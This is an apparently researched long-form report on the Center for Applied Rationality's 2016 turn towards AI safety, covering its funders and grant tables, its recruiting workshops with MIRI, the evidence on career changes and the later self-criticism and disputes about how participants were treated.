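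Open Philanthropy was satisfied overall, despite the apparent lack of an annual review for 2016. In *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, its write-up of a two-year, $1,000,000 renewal, it judged that CFAR had "largely met its milestones". It would now judge CFAR mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's careers. Open Philanthropy described its own interest and CFAR's in almost the same words as before, so CFAR's public adoption of AI safety had made no visible difference to what its funder said it was paying for.

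### Seven grants and an exit

Open Philanthropy lists seven grants to CFAR, worth $4,314,000 in all:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 |
| July 2016 | General support, including EuroSPARC | $1,035,000 |
| May 2017 | European Summer Program on Rationality | $340,000 |
| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 |
| January 2018 | General support | $1,000,000 |
| February 2020 | General support (exit grant) | $375,000 |
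| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 |

Nearly half of this money, about $2 million including EuroSPARC, was for teenagers' camps. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) that it was "especially interested" in the possibility that students would learn about effective altruism and AI risk. The European programme took about 40 students aged 16 to 19. According to Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected the programme to direct them towards problems that Open Philanthropy considered important. The 2022 grant had a similar stated purpose, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, but referred to global catastrophic risks in general. These statements of the funder's hopes do not establish what the instructors taught.

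An exit grant is a final grant that gives an organisation time to find other money after a funder decides to stop supporting it. CFAR's was enough for about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy did not say in its write-up why it was ending support, although it had given reasons to at least one other charity, Future of Research, which works on improving science. When it made that charity an exit grant of $150,000, it explained that it had given less attention to science policy than it expected and could not properly evaluate the charity's work. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* reproduces the explanation.

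Open Philanthropy published no reason for ending its general support of CFAR. CFAR may have failed to provide the evidence about careers that Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2018, or Open Philanthropy may have found better uses for the money. CFAR was still running its workshops with MIRI, so it had not lost the funding by abandoning AI. Open Philanthropy also continued to support SPARC, so it had withdrawn only from CFAR's general budget.

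On 30 December 2019, a few weeks before the exit grant, CFAR's director warned in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* that CFAR's long-term sources of funding were "uncertain" and that this made it hard to plan (Telleen-Lawton, 2019). The appeal raised $225,552, more than its $200,000 target but far less than the $650,000 CFAR had hoped for at best.

### Other funders concerned with AI risk

Other funders had paid CFAR for work connected with AI before Open Philanthropy did. MIRI's fee for the 2015 Summer Fellows Program and the Future of Life Institute's grant for the workshop for AI students together equal about 22% of CFAR's income that year. The Future of Life Institute also gave SPARC a three-year grant worth about $30,000 a year. According to the grant's project summary, SPARC would emphasize AI and choosing a career, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration".

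If money drew CFAR towards AI, it began to do so a year before Open Philanthropy's first grant. These earlier payments also gave CFAR a more direct incentive, because they paid for particular programmes. CFAR could spend general support on whatever it thought best, but once it accepted a fee to train AI researchers, it had to train them.

The largest of the other funders was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's four founders, set up in 2017, after the announcement. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. In an overview of its finances, CFAR put its 2018 income at about $2.2 million, half of it from BERI. Of BERI's share, $800,000 was for the down payment on a permanent workshop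 venue in Bodega Bay, California.

Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes an unrestricted grant of $150,000 to CFAR from the fund, which pools donations from effective altruists. The grant was 17% of the $875,150 distributed in that round and three times what MIRI received. CFAR was short of money because it had held no fundraiser in 2018, after a controversy over how a council of its alumni had handled allegations of sexual harassment. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* also lists 2019 grants of $110,000 and $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on existential risk. These grants came too late to have caused CFAR's 2016 decision, but they may have made it harder to reverse.

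### Grants, fees and individual donors

CFAR's tax returns show how much it came to depend on grants and gifts, which the returns combine as "contributions". Programme income is mostly workshop fees.

| Year | Contributions | Programme income | Programme income as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $346,064 | $214,544 | 38% |
| 2014 | $857,842 | $84,147 | 9% |
| 2015 | $661,491 | $243,914 | 27% |
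| 2016 | $1,724,513 | $252,193 | 13% |
| 2017 | $1,792,753 | $306,313 | 15% |
| 2018 | $3,718,665 | $140,171 | 4% |
| 2019 | $1,396,587 | $162,738 | 10% |

Programme income for 2014 is surprisingly low for a year with nine workshops, so CFAR may have classified some fees differently. The total for 2018 is much higher than the $2.2 million in CFAR's own overview. The return may cover projects that shared CFAR's legal identity, such as LessWrong, or count two-year grants in full in their first year.

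Programme income rose slightly in 2016, when Open Philanthropy's money arrived, and again in 2017, but contributions grew much faster. Open Philanthropy provided 44% of the 2016 contributions if CFAR recorded only the first-year portions of the two grants ($764,500 in total), or 78% if it recorded both grants in full.

CFAR still relied on individual donors. In December 2017 it asked them for $740,000 towards an ideal 2018 budget of about $1.2 million (CFAR 2017). It expected at least $400,000 from an institution and only about $60,000 in profit from two mainline workshops. The appeal raised $759,829. Some donors had said they would stop giving because of the new aim, but a year later CFAR could evidently find enough others. The total does not show whether most of the money came from a few large donations.

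The appeal also explains why CFAR's AI work depended on donations. Mainline workshops made a profit, while special programmes usually had to be free to attract the strongest participants. With full funding, CFAR planned to run two mainline workshops and about 24 special programmes, eleven of them on AI safety or existential risk. If the appeal raised nothing, CFAR would run about nine mainline workshops at a profit of $30,000 each. The resulting $270,000 would pay for about eleven special programmes, four or five of them on AI safety or existential risk.

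More donations therefore meant more work on AI and fewer open workshops. Someone who donated that winter because they liked CFAR's general courses would have helped it run fewer of them. In this way, funders could change what CFAR did without wanting to change its aims.

### Whether the money came before the aim

The dates count against the idea that Open Philanthropy caused CFAR to choose AI safety. Salamon had published most of the reasoning in January 2016, four months before Open Philanthropy's first grant to CFAR. In the December announcement, she wrote that CFAR had been "backchaining partly" from AI safety since before *The Economist*, *Newsweek* and President Obama were discussing it. She did not mention funders as a reason for the new focus. She might have left them out even if they had mattered, but if CFAR had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, it would more naturally have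 made effective altruism its official aim. Open Philanthropy also paid for Galef's Update Project, which took no position on AI, so it evidently did not insist on AI safety.

The evidence better supports the view that Open Philanthropy rewarded an aim CFAR already had. It considered CFAR's values and goals broadly aligned with its own, and it wanted more of the recruiting that CFAR had already done. Such a reward can still affect an organisation by strengthening the people whose plans the funder likes. Galef and Smith had wanted a neutral school, and no funder is known to have offered a comparable sum for one.

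CFAR and its funders may also have reached the same view of AI because they belonged to the same small community, not because the funding influenced CFAR. Critch helped found CFAR, worked as a research fellow at MIRI, and then started the charity that provided half of CFAR's income in 2018. Nick Beckstead, who investigated Open Philanthropy's general grants of 2016 and 2018, later advised the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy believed that CFAR's workshops had contributed significantly to the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which went on to fund CFAR.

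The same closeness makes influence hard to rule out. Beckstead and his colleagues had several conversations with Salamon before the July grant, and they might have hinted at AI in one of them without the published conditions reflecting it. But CFAR's interest in AI is too old for Open Philanthropy to have created it. The grant more plausibly affected when CFAR declared its aim and whether it could afford to stop pursuing a thousand new students a year. Drafts of the grant proposal or emails from early 2016 would be a reason to reconsider if they showed that CFAR's plans for AI grew during the negotiations.

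## Whether the new focus brought people into AI safety work

When Open Philanthropy renewed its grant in 2018, it planned to judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programmes improved people's careers. CFAR's most impressive figure came from its *Progress Report & Future Plans* at the end of 2019, in which a staff member counted 66 technical AI safety researchers at MIRI, two university centres, and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and workshops had played at least a "non-trivial causal role" in 15 or more of their careers.

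Fifteen careers is a lot for a field that small. But the figure covers everyone who came to a workshop since CFAR began, so it doesn't show how many of those careers resulted even partly from the December 2016 decision.

### From open workshops to recruiting for MIRI

In the first year under the new aim, most of CFAR's workshops were still open to people from any field. CFAR ran five introductory workshops from February to May, newly trained instructors ran another in Seattle in June, and three more followed in October, two of them in Prague (CFAR, 2017). Two "Tier II" workshops for alumni brought the year's total to eleven. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists only eight because it omits the October workshops.

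CFAR's main AI programme in 2017 was the AI Summer Fellows Program, which took up most of September. CFAR had run similar programmes in 2015 and 2016 because MIRI asked for them. MIRI didn't need one in 2017, but CFAR ran it anyway to get better at helping people work on AI risk, which is the clearest sign of the new aim in that year's calendar.

CFAR gained 275 new alumni in 2017, up from 167 in 2016. Critics had feared that an official cause would keep people away. The extra workshops more than offset any such loss, though people sceptical of AI risk may still have stayed away.

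CFAR and MIRI made a bigger change in February 2018, when they began a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). MIRI had just announced that it wanted about ten new research staff within two years. CFAR described the workshops as a way to recruit and train programmers for technical AI safety research, and said they were designed primarily to benefit MIRI.

According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the workshops lasted four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay and were free, including flights. MIRI looked for people in communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers, who build software largely out of mathematical functions. Most participants seem to have passed a technical interview before being invited. About half the material was on rationality, and the rest covered AI risk, including forecasting, competing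 views of where the technical problems lie, and possible lines of research.

CFAR and MIRI held eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, usually for about 15 people. MIRI (2019) planned ten more for 2020, but the pandemic stopped the series early that year. The two organisations also ran a longer summer programme. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) describes it as a retreat for mathematicians and programmers who already had "a serious interest" in the technical problem, whereas AIRCS also took people who were new to the problem.

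Together the two programmes made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019. CFAR had kept its total number of workshop days roughly constant since 2017, so this recruiting replaced other workshops.

### The case studies of January 2017

CFAR published its case studies of alumni a month after the announcement. MIRI's researchers guessed what they would have done without CFAR, and some gave numerical estimates.

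Patrick LaVictoire, who attended a workshop in 2012, thought that CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. If so, half of the people in his position who joined MIRI would have done so without CFAR, and CFAR could claim half the credit for his career there. Jessica Taylor, who led one of MIRI's two research agendas, thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined without CFAR. By these estimates, CFAR's effect on the two of them amounted to a gain of 0.6 to 1 researcher.

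For others, CFAR mainly changed the timing. Scott Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a graduate student. After the 2015 Summer Fellows Program, he finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI. He guessed that otherwise he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post. Benya Fallenstein had worked with MIRI before her 2013 workshop but was reluctant to leave her doctoral programme. A conversation with a CFAR staff member helped her see why, and she found ways around the difficulties.

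Nate Soares, MIRI's director, said that if one of MIRI's researchers had not joined between 2013 and 2016, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team. If he was right, CFAR's part in these hires was more valuable than if MIRI could have filled the jobs with equally good people.

The case studies also describe how CFAR helped create the Future of Life Institute, founded in March 2014. Four of its five founders were CFAR alumni. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, had not given AI safety much thought before she attended one of the 2011 camps, held before CFAR was independent. When she moved to Boston for her doctorate that autumn, she looked up people she had met at the camp and became active in the city's rationality community. In 2013 she and several others started a shared house called Citadel.

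Three of the other founders, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, went to a CFAR workshop in March 2013 and met the Boston group that autumn. They already wanted to do something about existential risk, and the group gave them volunteers and a place to work. Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community, the institute would probably not have been founded in the same form and its 2015 conference on AI safety might not have happened. But she thought some of the founders would most likely have started another project to reduce existential risk.

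CFAR introduced the institute's best-known founders to people who could help them act on their concern about existential risk, but it probably was not the source of that concern. Krakovna's career is better evidence of recruitment, since she came to AI safety through people she had met at a camp and later joined DeepMind's safety team.

The case studies of Arbital, the discussion website where Zolayvar had raised the question of CFAR's focus, describe larger career changes. All four members of its team were CFAR alumni. Zolayvar had been an engineer at Google who gave mainly to charities fighting global poverty, and her best guess was that without CFAR she would still be doing something similar. Eric Rogstad thought he would have had an ordinary software job and given away a tenth of his income. Neither had been working directly on existential risk, so CFAR can claim more credit for their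 changes than for Garrabrant's. But Arbital was a small start-up, and its value for AI safety lay mostly in the future.

### What CFAR counted in its survey

CFAR chose those stories because they were successes. To find out how common such changes were, it surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again in June 2017. According to its impact report (CFAR, 2017), it asked alumni whether their positive effect on the world had increased because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently.

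Staff then read each answer and counted a person only if their current path seemed high-impact, it was substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had played a significant role in the change. People who had not yet achieved anything could count if they were taking concrete steps. Donors generally counted only if they had given at least $5,000 more to effective charities than they would have without CFAR.

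Of 894 alumni, 159 met the standard, or about 18%. CFAR sorted them by their main type of work:

| Main type of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| Preparing for a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Effective altruist work or career plans | 27 |
| Effective altruist or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
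| Working with CFAR or its summer camps | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Only 43 of the 159 clearly belong to AI safety. Of these, 15 were at MIRI and 28 were preparing for a career in the field but did not yet have a job in it or a record of relevant work. Some of the 19 at other organisations also worked on AI safety, since that group included people at DeepMind and OpenAI. Even if all 19 did, only 34 people had moved beyond preparing for a career in the field.

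CFAR also asked 29 of its most influential alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22. It dropped five because CFAR did not seem to have affected their paths much. The interviewers asked what a "counterfactual you" who had never met CFAR would be doing. This was a sensible way to discourage flattery, because people who want to sound capable tend to say they would have done well anyway.

The staff considered what percentage of the credit CFAR deserved in each case but did not publish the percentages. They said that in 13 of the 22 cases, the gain seemed worth at least as much as a new employee at an effective altruist organisation. Outsiders could not check this because the profiles were private.

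### Recruits from the later workshops

For AIRCS, CFAR counted jobs, which are easier to verify than expected impact. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reported that eight people had taken new full-time jobs in AI safety after attending, and that about half of them said the workshops had played a "substantial" role. By December the total was 12 jobs or internships, and CFAR believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial" role in nine. The share credited to the workshops therefore rose from about half to three-quarters, but the December figure used a lower standard.

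The sixteen workshops had about 15 people each, or roughly 240 places in total, so about one place in 20 led to a job or internship. The rate per person was a little higher, because some people came more than once. By December, two of the interns and one of the full-time employees among the 12 had left those positions.

MIRI hired six of the workshops' graduates, which is consistent with its statement that its hires and job trials "typically" came from AIRCS. When MIRI published *2018 in review* (2019), it had added three of the ten research staff it wanted. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due in February. If all six graduates were research staff, they made up most of that growth.

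Some of MIRI's new staff were already in the field. Evan Hubinger had co-written a paper on AI safety and been an intern at OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy had been working independently on existential risk. A workshop could help MIRI assess a candidate like Kennedy without adding anyone to the field.

Oliver Habryka assessed CFAR in 2019 for the Long-Term Future Fund and disclosed that he ran LessWrong, which was technically part of CFAR. He thought CFAR's introductory workshops had helped many people move from the edge of the community into close contact with those working on existential risk. He doubted that this would continue, because many early staff had left and the current staff seemed less interested in those workshops. He liked the programmer workshops but expected MIRI to pay for them whether or not anyone else funded CFAR.

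Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in late 2020, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. It asked what had most increased their positive impact. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed CFAR in a "second tier" of influences, alongside OpenAI and LessWrong and behind groups such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours. When respondents named AIRCS or the summer fellowship among their top influences, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI.

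This survey is better evidence than CFAR's own because respondents compared CFAR with 33 other influences, and CFAR was not the one asking. But Open Philanthropy mainly invited people it already considered promising, so it heard very little from people CFAR had put off. Rose also thought most of the recorded influences dated from 2015 to 2018, a period that began before CFAR's 2016 decision and ended after it.

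### The cost of one career change

CFAR did not publish what AIRCS cost, but its income allows a rough estimate. It received about $2.2 million in 2018, including $800,000 for the venue, and about $1.56 million in 2019. Without the venue money, that is about $2.96 million over two years. CFAR gave about a third of its staff time to AIRCS, and a third of that income suggests a cost of about $990,000.

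If CFAR gets full credit for the nine jobs and internships to which the workshops contributed, each cost $990,000 ÷ 9, or about $110,000. If it gets a quarter of the credit, the nine count as 2.25 career changes, and each cost about $440,000. A quarter is a reasonable figure to try because it falls within the range Taylor gave and is half of what LaVictoire's estimate implies. Including MIRI's spending on the workshops would raise both results.

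For comparison, MIRI expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 with a research team of 20, or $340,000 per researcher. Even at a quarter of the credit, finding a researcher cost about as much as employing one at MIRI for 16 months. That could be a good price for a researcher who stays for years, but a poor one for an intern who leaves after a summer.

A donor would also need to know whether further money would achieve as much as earlier money had. Salamon thought it would, writing in 2017 that the good CFAR did was almost proportional to the number of free programmes it could run. That would not hold if later groups were less promising.

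### How far to trust the counts

All these results are self-reported. Alumni who enjoyed a workshop and made friends there may give it too much credit for a decision they were already close to making. A reader of CFAR's year-end review pointed out that the impact report did not list the unreliability of self-reports among its limitations. The survey could also have missed real changes. About half the alumni did not reply, and CFAR counted about a quarter of those who did as unchanged because they had given too little information.

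Many of the people CFAR counted were also heading towards AI safety before they came. Of the 22 alumni in the profiles, 12 worked directly on AI safety. All 12 knew about the subject before they attended, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Similarly, 32% of alumni who had previously been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community met CFAR's standard for increased impact, compared with 14% of the others.

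CFAR estimated that a participant in a special AI programme gained about 3.3 times as much expected impact as one at a mainline workshop. The AI programmes may have been better at changing careers, but they also admitted people who were more likely to work on AI in any case, which makes the two types of programme hard to compare. If a school starts choosing such people, more of its alumni will enter the field even if its teaching doesn't change their plans.

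The figure of 38 researchers out of 66 has the same problem. CFAR held a workshop for MIRI's existing researchers in November 2017, and anyone who attended it as their first workshop had entered the field without CFAR's help. The figure of 15 careers is more useful, because CFAR at least tried to judge whether a workshop had made a difference.

CFAR also had no comparison group to show how many similar people entered AI safety without a workshop, at a time when the field was attracting more money and attention. It could have created one by holding a lottery for places among borderline applicants. Suppose 100 of these applicants attended and 100 did not, and two years later 12 of the first group and nine of the second worked in AI safety. CFAR could point to 12 attendees in the field, but the workshops would have added only about three people. A difference that small could be due to chance,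 so CFAR would have needed to repeat the lottery for several years.

A comparison group could also reveal harm. CFAR acknowledged that it might have drawn some people away from more useful work, and that interviews with its most successful alumni would tend to miss those people. For example, CFAR's figures might never include a promising biologist who gave up vaccine research to study AI and then left the field after a year.

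### Whether the 2016 decision made the difference

CFAR's best-known successes came before the decision. Every workshop credited in the case studies took place between 2011 and 2015, and the Future of Life Institute was almost three years old when Salamon announced the new aim. The 159 people in the impact report had come to CFAR by June 2017, most of them before 2017. Many of the successes came from general workshops. Fallenstein, Taylor and LaVictoire attended those, as did the three Future of Life Institute founders who came in 2013. This supports the critics who valued CFAR as a broad entry point to AI safety.

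Workshops can take years to affect a career, which complicates any comparison of the periods before and after the refocus. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen attended the Summer Fellows Program in 2015, and MIRI listed him among its new research staff for 2017. Someone who counted hires by year would attribute his hiring to the refocus, although it resulted from a programme held before it.

The numbers for MIRI suggest at most a modest increase in recruitment. By mid-2017, 15 alumni had worked at or with MIRI because of CFAR, or about three a year since 2012. AIRCS produced six hires in its first 22 months, also about three a year. The earlier total includes people who only collaborated with MIRI, and the later one leaves out recruits from other programmes, so the hiring rate probably rose. But MIRI was also trying to grow much faster in the later period and had the money to do so.

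AIRCS is the program most likely to have resulted from the decision. With AI safety as its official aim, CFAR could more easily give half of its workshops to recruiting researchers, and its staff had less reason to object. But MIRI's hiring plan gave CFAR a separate reason to run AIRCS, and CFAR had already trained researchers for MIRI in 2015, before it had an official cause. Also, CFAR devoted half of its workshops to AI safety in 2018 and 2019, which was close to the share the lawyer had proposed for a CFAR with no official cause.

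The decision therefore probably made it easier for CFAR to recruit for AI safety on this scale, but CFAR could have done much of the same work without it. How much this recruiting achieved also depends on the value of MIRI's research, since MIRI benefited most from the recruiting. CFAR told donors in 2019 that if they thought little of MIRI's work, they should lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. Also in 2019, Soares described MIRI's progress that year as steady but "slower than expected".

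## Whether the focus harmed the teaching and participants' trust, and how CFAR later revised it

Opponents of the 2016 decision predicted that an official cause would bias CFAR's methods, that work on AI would give it too little feedback to notice the bias, and that students would feel pressure to share the staff's views. Salamon later agreed with much of this in several reassessments published between 2020 and 2025. Her most specific admissions concern the free workshops that CFAR ran with MIRI from 2018 to recruit programmers.

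### Early doubts

In December 2019 CFAR's staff took questions on LessWrong for a day. The topics they proposed in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019) included whether the organisation should have a less general name, and why it recruited so much for AI alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) but "wouldn't be happy doing only that". The staff were explaining CFAR's mixture of work rather than admitting a mistake, but the question about the name suggests they knew it implied a broader school than the one they were running.

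A staff member answered that people who take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously tend to go wrong in certain standard ways, and that CFAR should help them stay sane and sensible. Four weeks later, Salamon developed this idea in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), which distinguishes two ways people learn by tinkering. A child who whittles a stick learns how wood and knives behave, which is reality-revealing. Tinkering is often reality-masking when some other part of the mind learns to control what the person notices. For instance, a hypothetical researcher whose project is failing might learn a technique for calming anxiety, work contentedly for another year, and miss the warning that the anxiety contained.

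Salamon wished she had understood this distinction when CFAR began, since she thought it almost necessary for developing psychological techniques without harming people. She connected the danger with AI but not yet with recruiting. One puzzled reader restated the problems she had worked on, which included how to stop people from rejecting ideas merely because they sound absurd, and how to get them to accept evidence that lacks social approval. Anyone trying to explain AI risk in those years had to solve both problems, but people who stop rejecting absurd-sounding ideas also lose some protection against bad ones.

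### Narrative syncing

Salamon addressed recruiting in *Narrative Syncing* (2022). She used the term for sentences meant mainly to get a group to think or talk about something in the same way, rather than to describe the world. "We don't shout around here" is an example when the speaker is laying down a rule. Groups need some narrative syncing to agree on house rules and meeting times, but Salamon objected when people mistook it for information or disguised it as such.

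Salamon's main example was "Alec", a composite of several participants in the workshops for computer scientists. Alec asks which career to choose if he wants to help with AI risk. In one version of the conversation, she tells him she isn't sure, mentions some groups that are hiring, and advises him to work out his own view of the problem. He is frustrated and asks why he signed up. In another version, she recommends studying machine learning and applying to AI safety organisations. Alec is satisfied, but she feels "vaguely dirty" afterwards.

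She later concluded that Alec had wanted to know which careers would lead her, MIRI and the wider community to treat him as a committed member who deserved support, and had not really been asking for a forecast. If she could have the conversation again, she would tell him that the group tried not to have an approved answer and that she would share her own opinion but might change it.

Salamon thought disguised narrative syncing was harmful because someone like Alec could change his plans after mistaking a social rule for a prediction about what will help. It could also discourage other people from speaking freely. If everyone around Alec treats machine learning as the respectable choice, a participant who thinks more machine learning research will make AI more dangerous has a reason to keep quiet.

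In 2016 the commenter who proposed splitting CFAR feared that students at an AI safety organisation would feel this kind of pressure. In the story, some of the pressure comes from Alec, who wants somebody to tell him what to do. But Salamon admitted that elsewhere in the workshops she was signalling that she had a say in who belonged to the community and which ideas counted as legitimate. Her opinion carried that weight because she was recruiting, so a guest had much more to lose by disagreeing with her than by disagreeing with an instructor about how to build an exercise habit.

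Salamon has since become less satisfied with the concept of "narrative syncing". In *Believing In*, which GreaterWrong dates to February 2024, she explained some of the same behaviour differently. She now thinks "narrative syncing" describes it from the outside and misses the sincere commitment that people often have when they talk this way.

### A technique that persuaded people

Salamon published her most detailed self-criticism in the post *Comment reply* (2022), five weeks after *Narrative Syncing*. In it, she tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk. She called the post personal guesswork and had not consulted most of her former colleagues.

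Her main example was "internal double crux", a technique she had developed. A person using it holds a conversation between two sides of their mind, such as an abstract belief that AI is dangerous and a gut feeling that nothing terrible will happen. The sides exchange reasons until the person reaches a view that both can accept. Salamon had partly modelled it on how people read mathematics, checking that a proof is correct and then questioning it until they see why the theorem has to be true.

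Salamon took many people through a 90-minute version of the technique about AI risk, and gave it a prominent place in CFAR's workshops for computer scientists and in the MIRI summer programme. She wrote that a significant part of the reason was that it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. In hindsight, she thought it had often let the more verbal part of the mind overpower the rest, even when the verbal part was wrong. A man she calls Bob, who had burned out doing AI safety work, happily reported after a session with her that he was no longer very worried about this. He returned to the field and burned out badly again about a year later. Salamon had several similar stories, some about other subjects.

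This resembles the danger Ozy described in 2016 with the imaginary Deworming CFAR, whose staff dropped a good class because its graduates became less keen on deworming. Salamon instead promoted a doubtful exercise because its graduates became keener on AI safety. She wanted people to reason better and had told herself not to persuade anyone, but she could see within an hour or two whether a guest was taking AI risk more seriously, while it might take years to find out whether the guest was thinking more clearly.

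The lawyer had also predicted that AI safety would be a poor field for testing methods. Salamon had hoped for the opposite, expecting that caring about human survival would force CFAR to find techniques that really worked. But she found that it took too long to learn whether a technique helped with AI safety, while CFAR had plenty of evidence about whether it moved people into AI safety careers or made them likely to defer to MIRI.

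She made an important exception for CFAR's help with researchers' actual work, which sometimes gave it useful feedback. Focusing, a method developed by the philosopher Eugene Gendlin for putting vague feelings into words, gained respect at CFAR partly because it had helped with concrete research. This suggests that the recruiting harmed the teaching more than the subject of AI did.

Recruiting also affected what Salamon said at the workshops. Because MIRI kept some of its research secret, participants had to judge it partly by the people they met, so she wanted those people to look impressive. She avoided asking basic questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about doubts that went against MIRI's accepted views and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose classes partly to make the staff look competent. She considered this a fairly normal degree of "minor deceptiveness", but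 thought it made honest conversation harder.

It also failed the test she set in 2016, that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if people knew the method behind it. Participants would have been less impressed by an instructor's confident answers if they had known the instructor was avoiding questions she could not answer.

Several of the causes given in *Comment reply* have nothing to do with AI. Nobody understands the mind well enough to know what a change to it will do, and a mistaken change can damage the judgement a person needs to notice the mistake. Salamon mentions adults who decided as children never to get angry, so as not to resemble an angry parent, and only cut themselves off from their anger. Participants wanted to seem clever, and instructors wanted admiration. Teaching whatever pleased a class was also easier than spending months checking whether it helped anyone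 with practical work. A school with no view on AI would have faced all of these problems, and AI recruiting made them worse.

### Fear, status and deference

In her 2025 posts, Salamon wrote more about how she had viewed workshop participants than about particular techniques. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she wrote that she had been afraid of AI risk "all the time", and that although she tried to put it aside during workshops, she was also there to make progress on it. She found participants most worth her attention if they might do good AI safety work, give money, or organise and spread the community. She was too tired to take much interest in someone with an unfamiliar skill that CFAR might have learned from.

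She thought that she and other leaders had passed these standards on to the alumni, which narrowed their community. The lawyer had warned in 2016 that CFAR would lose the techniques that people with other interests might have contributed. Salamon's account suggests that CFAR could lose such techniques even when those people took part.

She also thought that CFAR had claimed more authority than it deserved. The focus on AI explains only part of this, because instructors who charge for any course have a reason to present their knowledge as valuable. She admitted that she had sometimes responded to public criticism by withholding information about how CFAR worked, so that people could not criticise its plans. She recalled that from 2014 to 2020 she would "freak out" when a serious discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she feared that her staff would become demoralised.

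Jack Carroll, an instructor, described a similar strain. Salamon reported that at a November 2025 workshop Carroll had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling "at war" with them. Carroll later said that this was an exaggeration and that they had always liked the participants in many ways, but at earlier workshops had felt like a CFAR representative with something to sell and had spent much of the time between classes hiding.

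In December 2025 CFAR also published a list of faults it still had to fix. In it, Salamon worried that vague claims about helping with AI risk could get guests used to deferring to instructors about what to do with their minds, and that these guests might later defer to cult leaders. "I speak from experience," she wrote. She gave no figures, but her worry is plausible, since a guest who believes humanity's survival is at stake may accept instructions that would otherwise seem strange.

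The list also included health. Some staff thought CFAR's techniques had made it harder, or at least no easier, to exercise, study textbooks slowly or be happy in a steady job. Salamon partly blamed an agitated atmosphere at the old workshops, including the suggestion that a technique might help decide "whether we'll all die". Two commenters reported the opposite about exercise. One had exercised regularly for ten years and used CFAR's techniques to keep the habit going. The problem was therefore not universal, though people who liked the techniques may have been more likely to reply.

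### The dispute over participants' trust

Jessica Taylor, who had once credited CFAR with helping to bring her to MIRI, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* in 2021. She wrote it in response to Zoe Curzi's account of her time at Leverage, another organisation close to the rationality community. Taylor also discussed the surrounding community, whose ideology MIRI and CFAR had influenced. According to one sympathetic reply, she was not claiming that CFAR was unusually bad, and her best guess was that it was less traumatising than Google.

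Some people in the discussion insisted that MIRI and CFAR were completely different organisations. An outsider pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the admission that CFAR had been a funnel into MIRI. Taylor worked for MIRI, so her experience there is weak evidence of how CFAR treated its guests. But CFAR was sending people to MIRI, so what happened to them afterwards matters to whether the recruiting was good for them.

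The sharpest criticism of CFAR came from Duncan Sabien, who worked there from 2015 to 2019, was its curriculum director for much of that time, and wrote its handbook. When CFAR announced new workshops in September 2025, he commented that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He claimed to have seen firsthand that certain staff did not reliably put participants' interests first. According to him, they had various agendas, often undisclosed and not only about AI, and some of them were still at CFAR.

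Sabien named no incidents and said there were limits on what he could reveal. One reader replied that a general accusation gives CFAR nothing specific to answer and could leave it under suspicion for years. Sabien thought that more than 95% of participants had experienced no such problem, but argued that their good experiences could not show that the others had been safe.

His statistical point is sound, and it applies to CFAR's reported average of 9.2 out of 10 for whether guests were glad they came. If five guests in a hundred gave a score of 2 and the other 95 averaged just under 9.6, the overall average would still be 9.2. The score is therefore compatible with harm to a few people, but that is not evidence that the harm happened.

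Salamon denied the charge, writing that she "did and do feel a duty of care" and that when she had an agenda relevant to a participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she generally told them. The mistakes she had admitted concerned narrative syncing and how the community was organised, not what CFAR owed to individuals. When someone objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who hide it, Salamon accepted that disclosure did not make her neutral.

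A colleague who had worked on the workshops for computer scientists supported her. The colleague wrote that these were openly recruitment events and that the website had said so. The colleague knew of no case of staff exploiting or mistreating a participant, but could speak only from personal experience. Unhappy participants mostly seemed to feel that they had wasted their time.

The colleague also described the workshops as strange. About a quarter of the programme was Circling, a practice in which people sit together and talk about what they feel and notice in one another in the moment. Staff might spend several days in deep personal conversation with a guest and then decide fairly quickly in a staff meeting that the guest was not good enough for MIRI. The colleague admitted this could feel callous, but thought the staff had handled it well overall.

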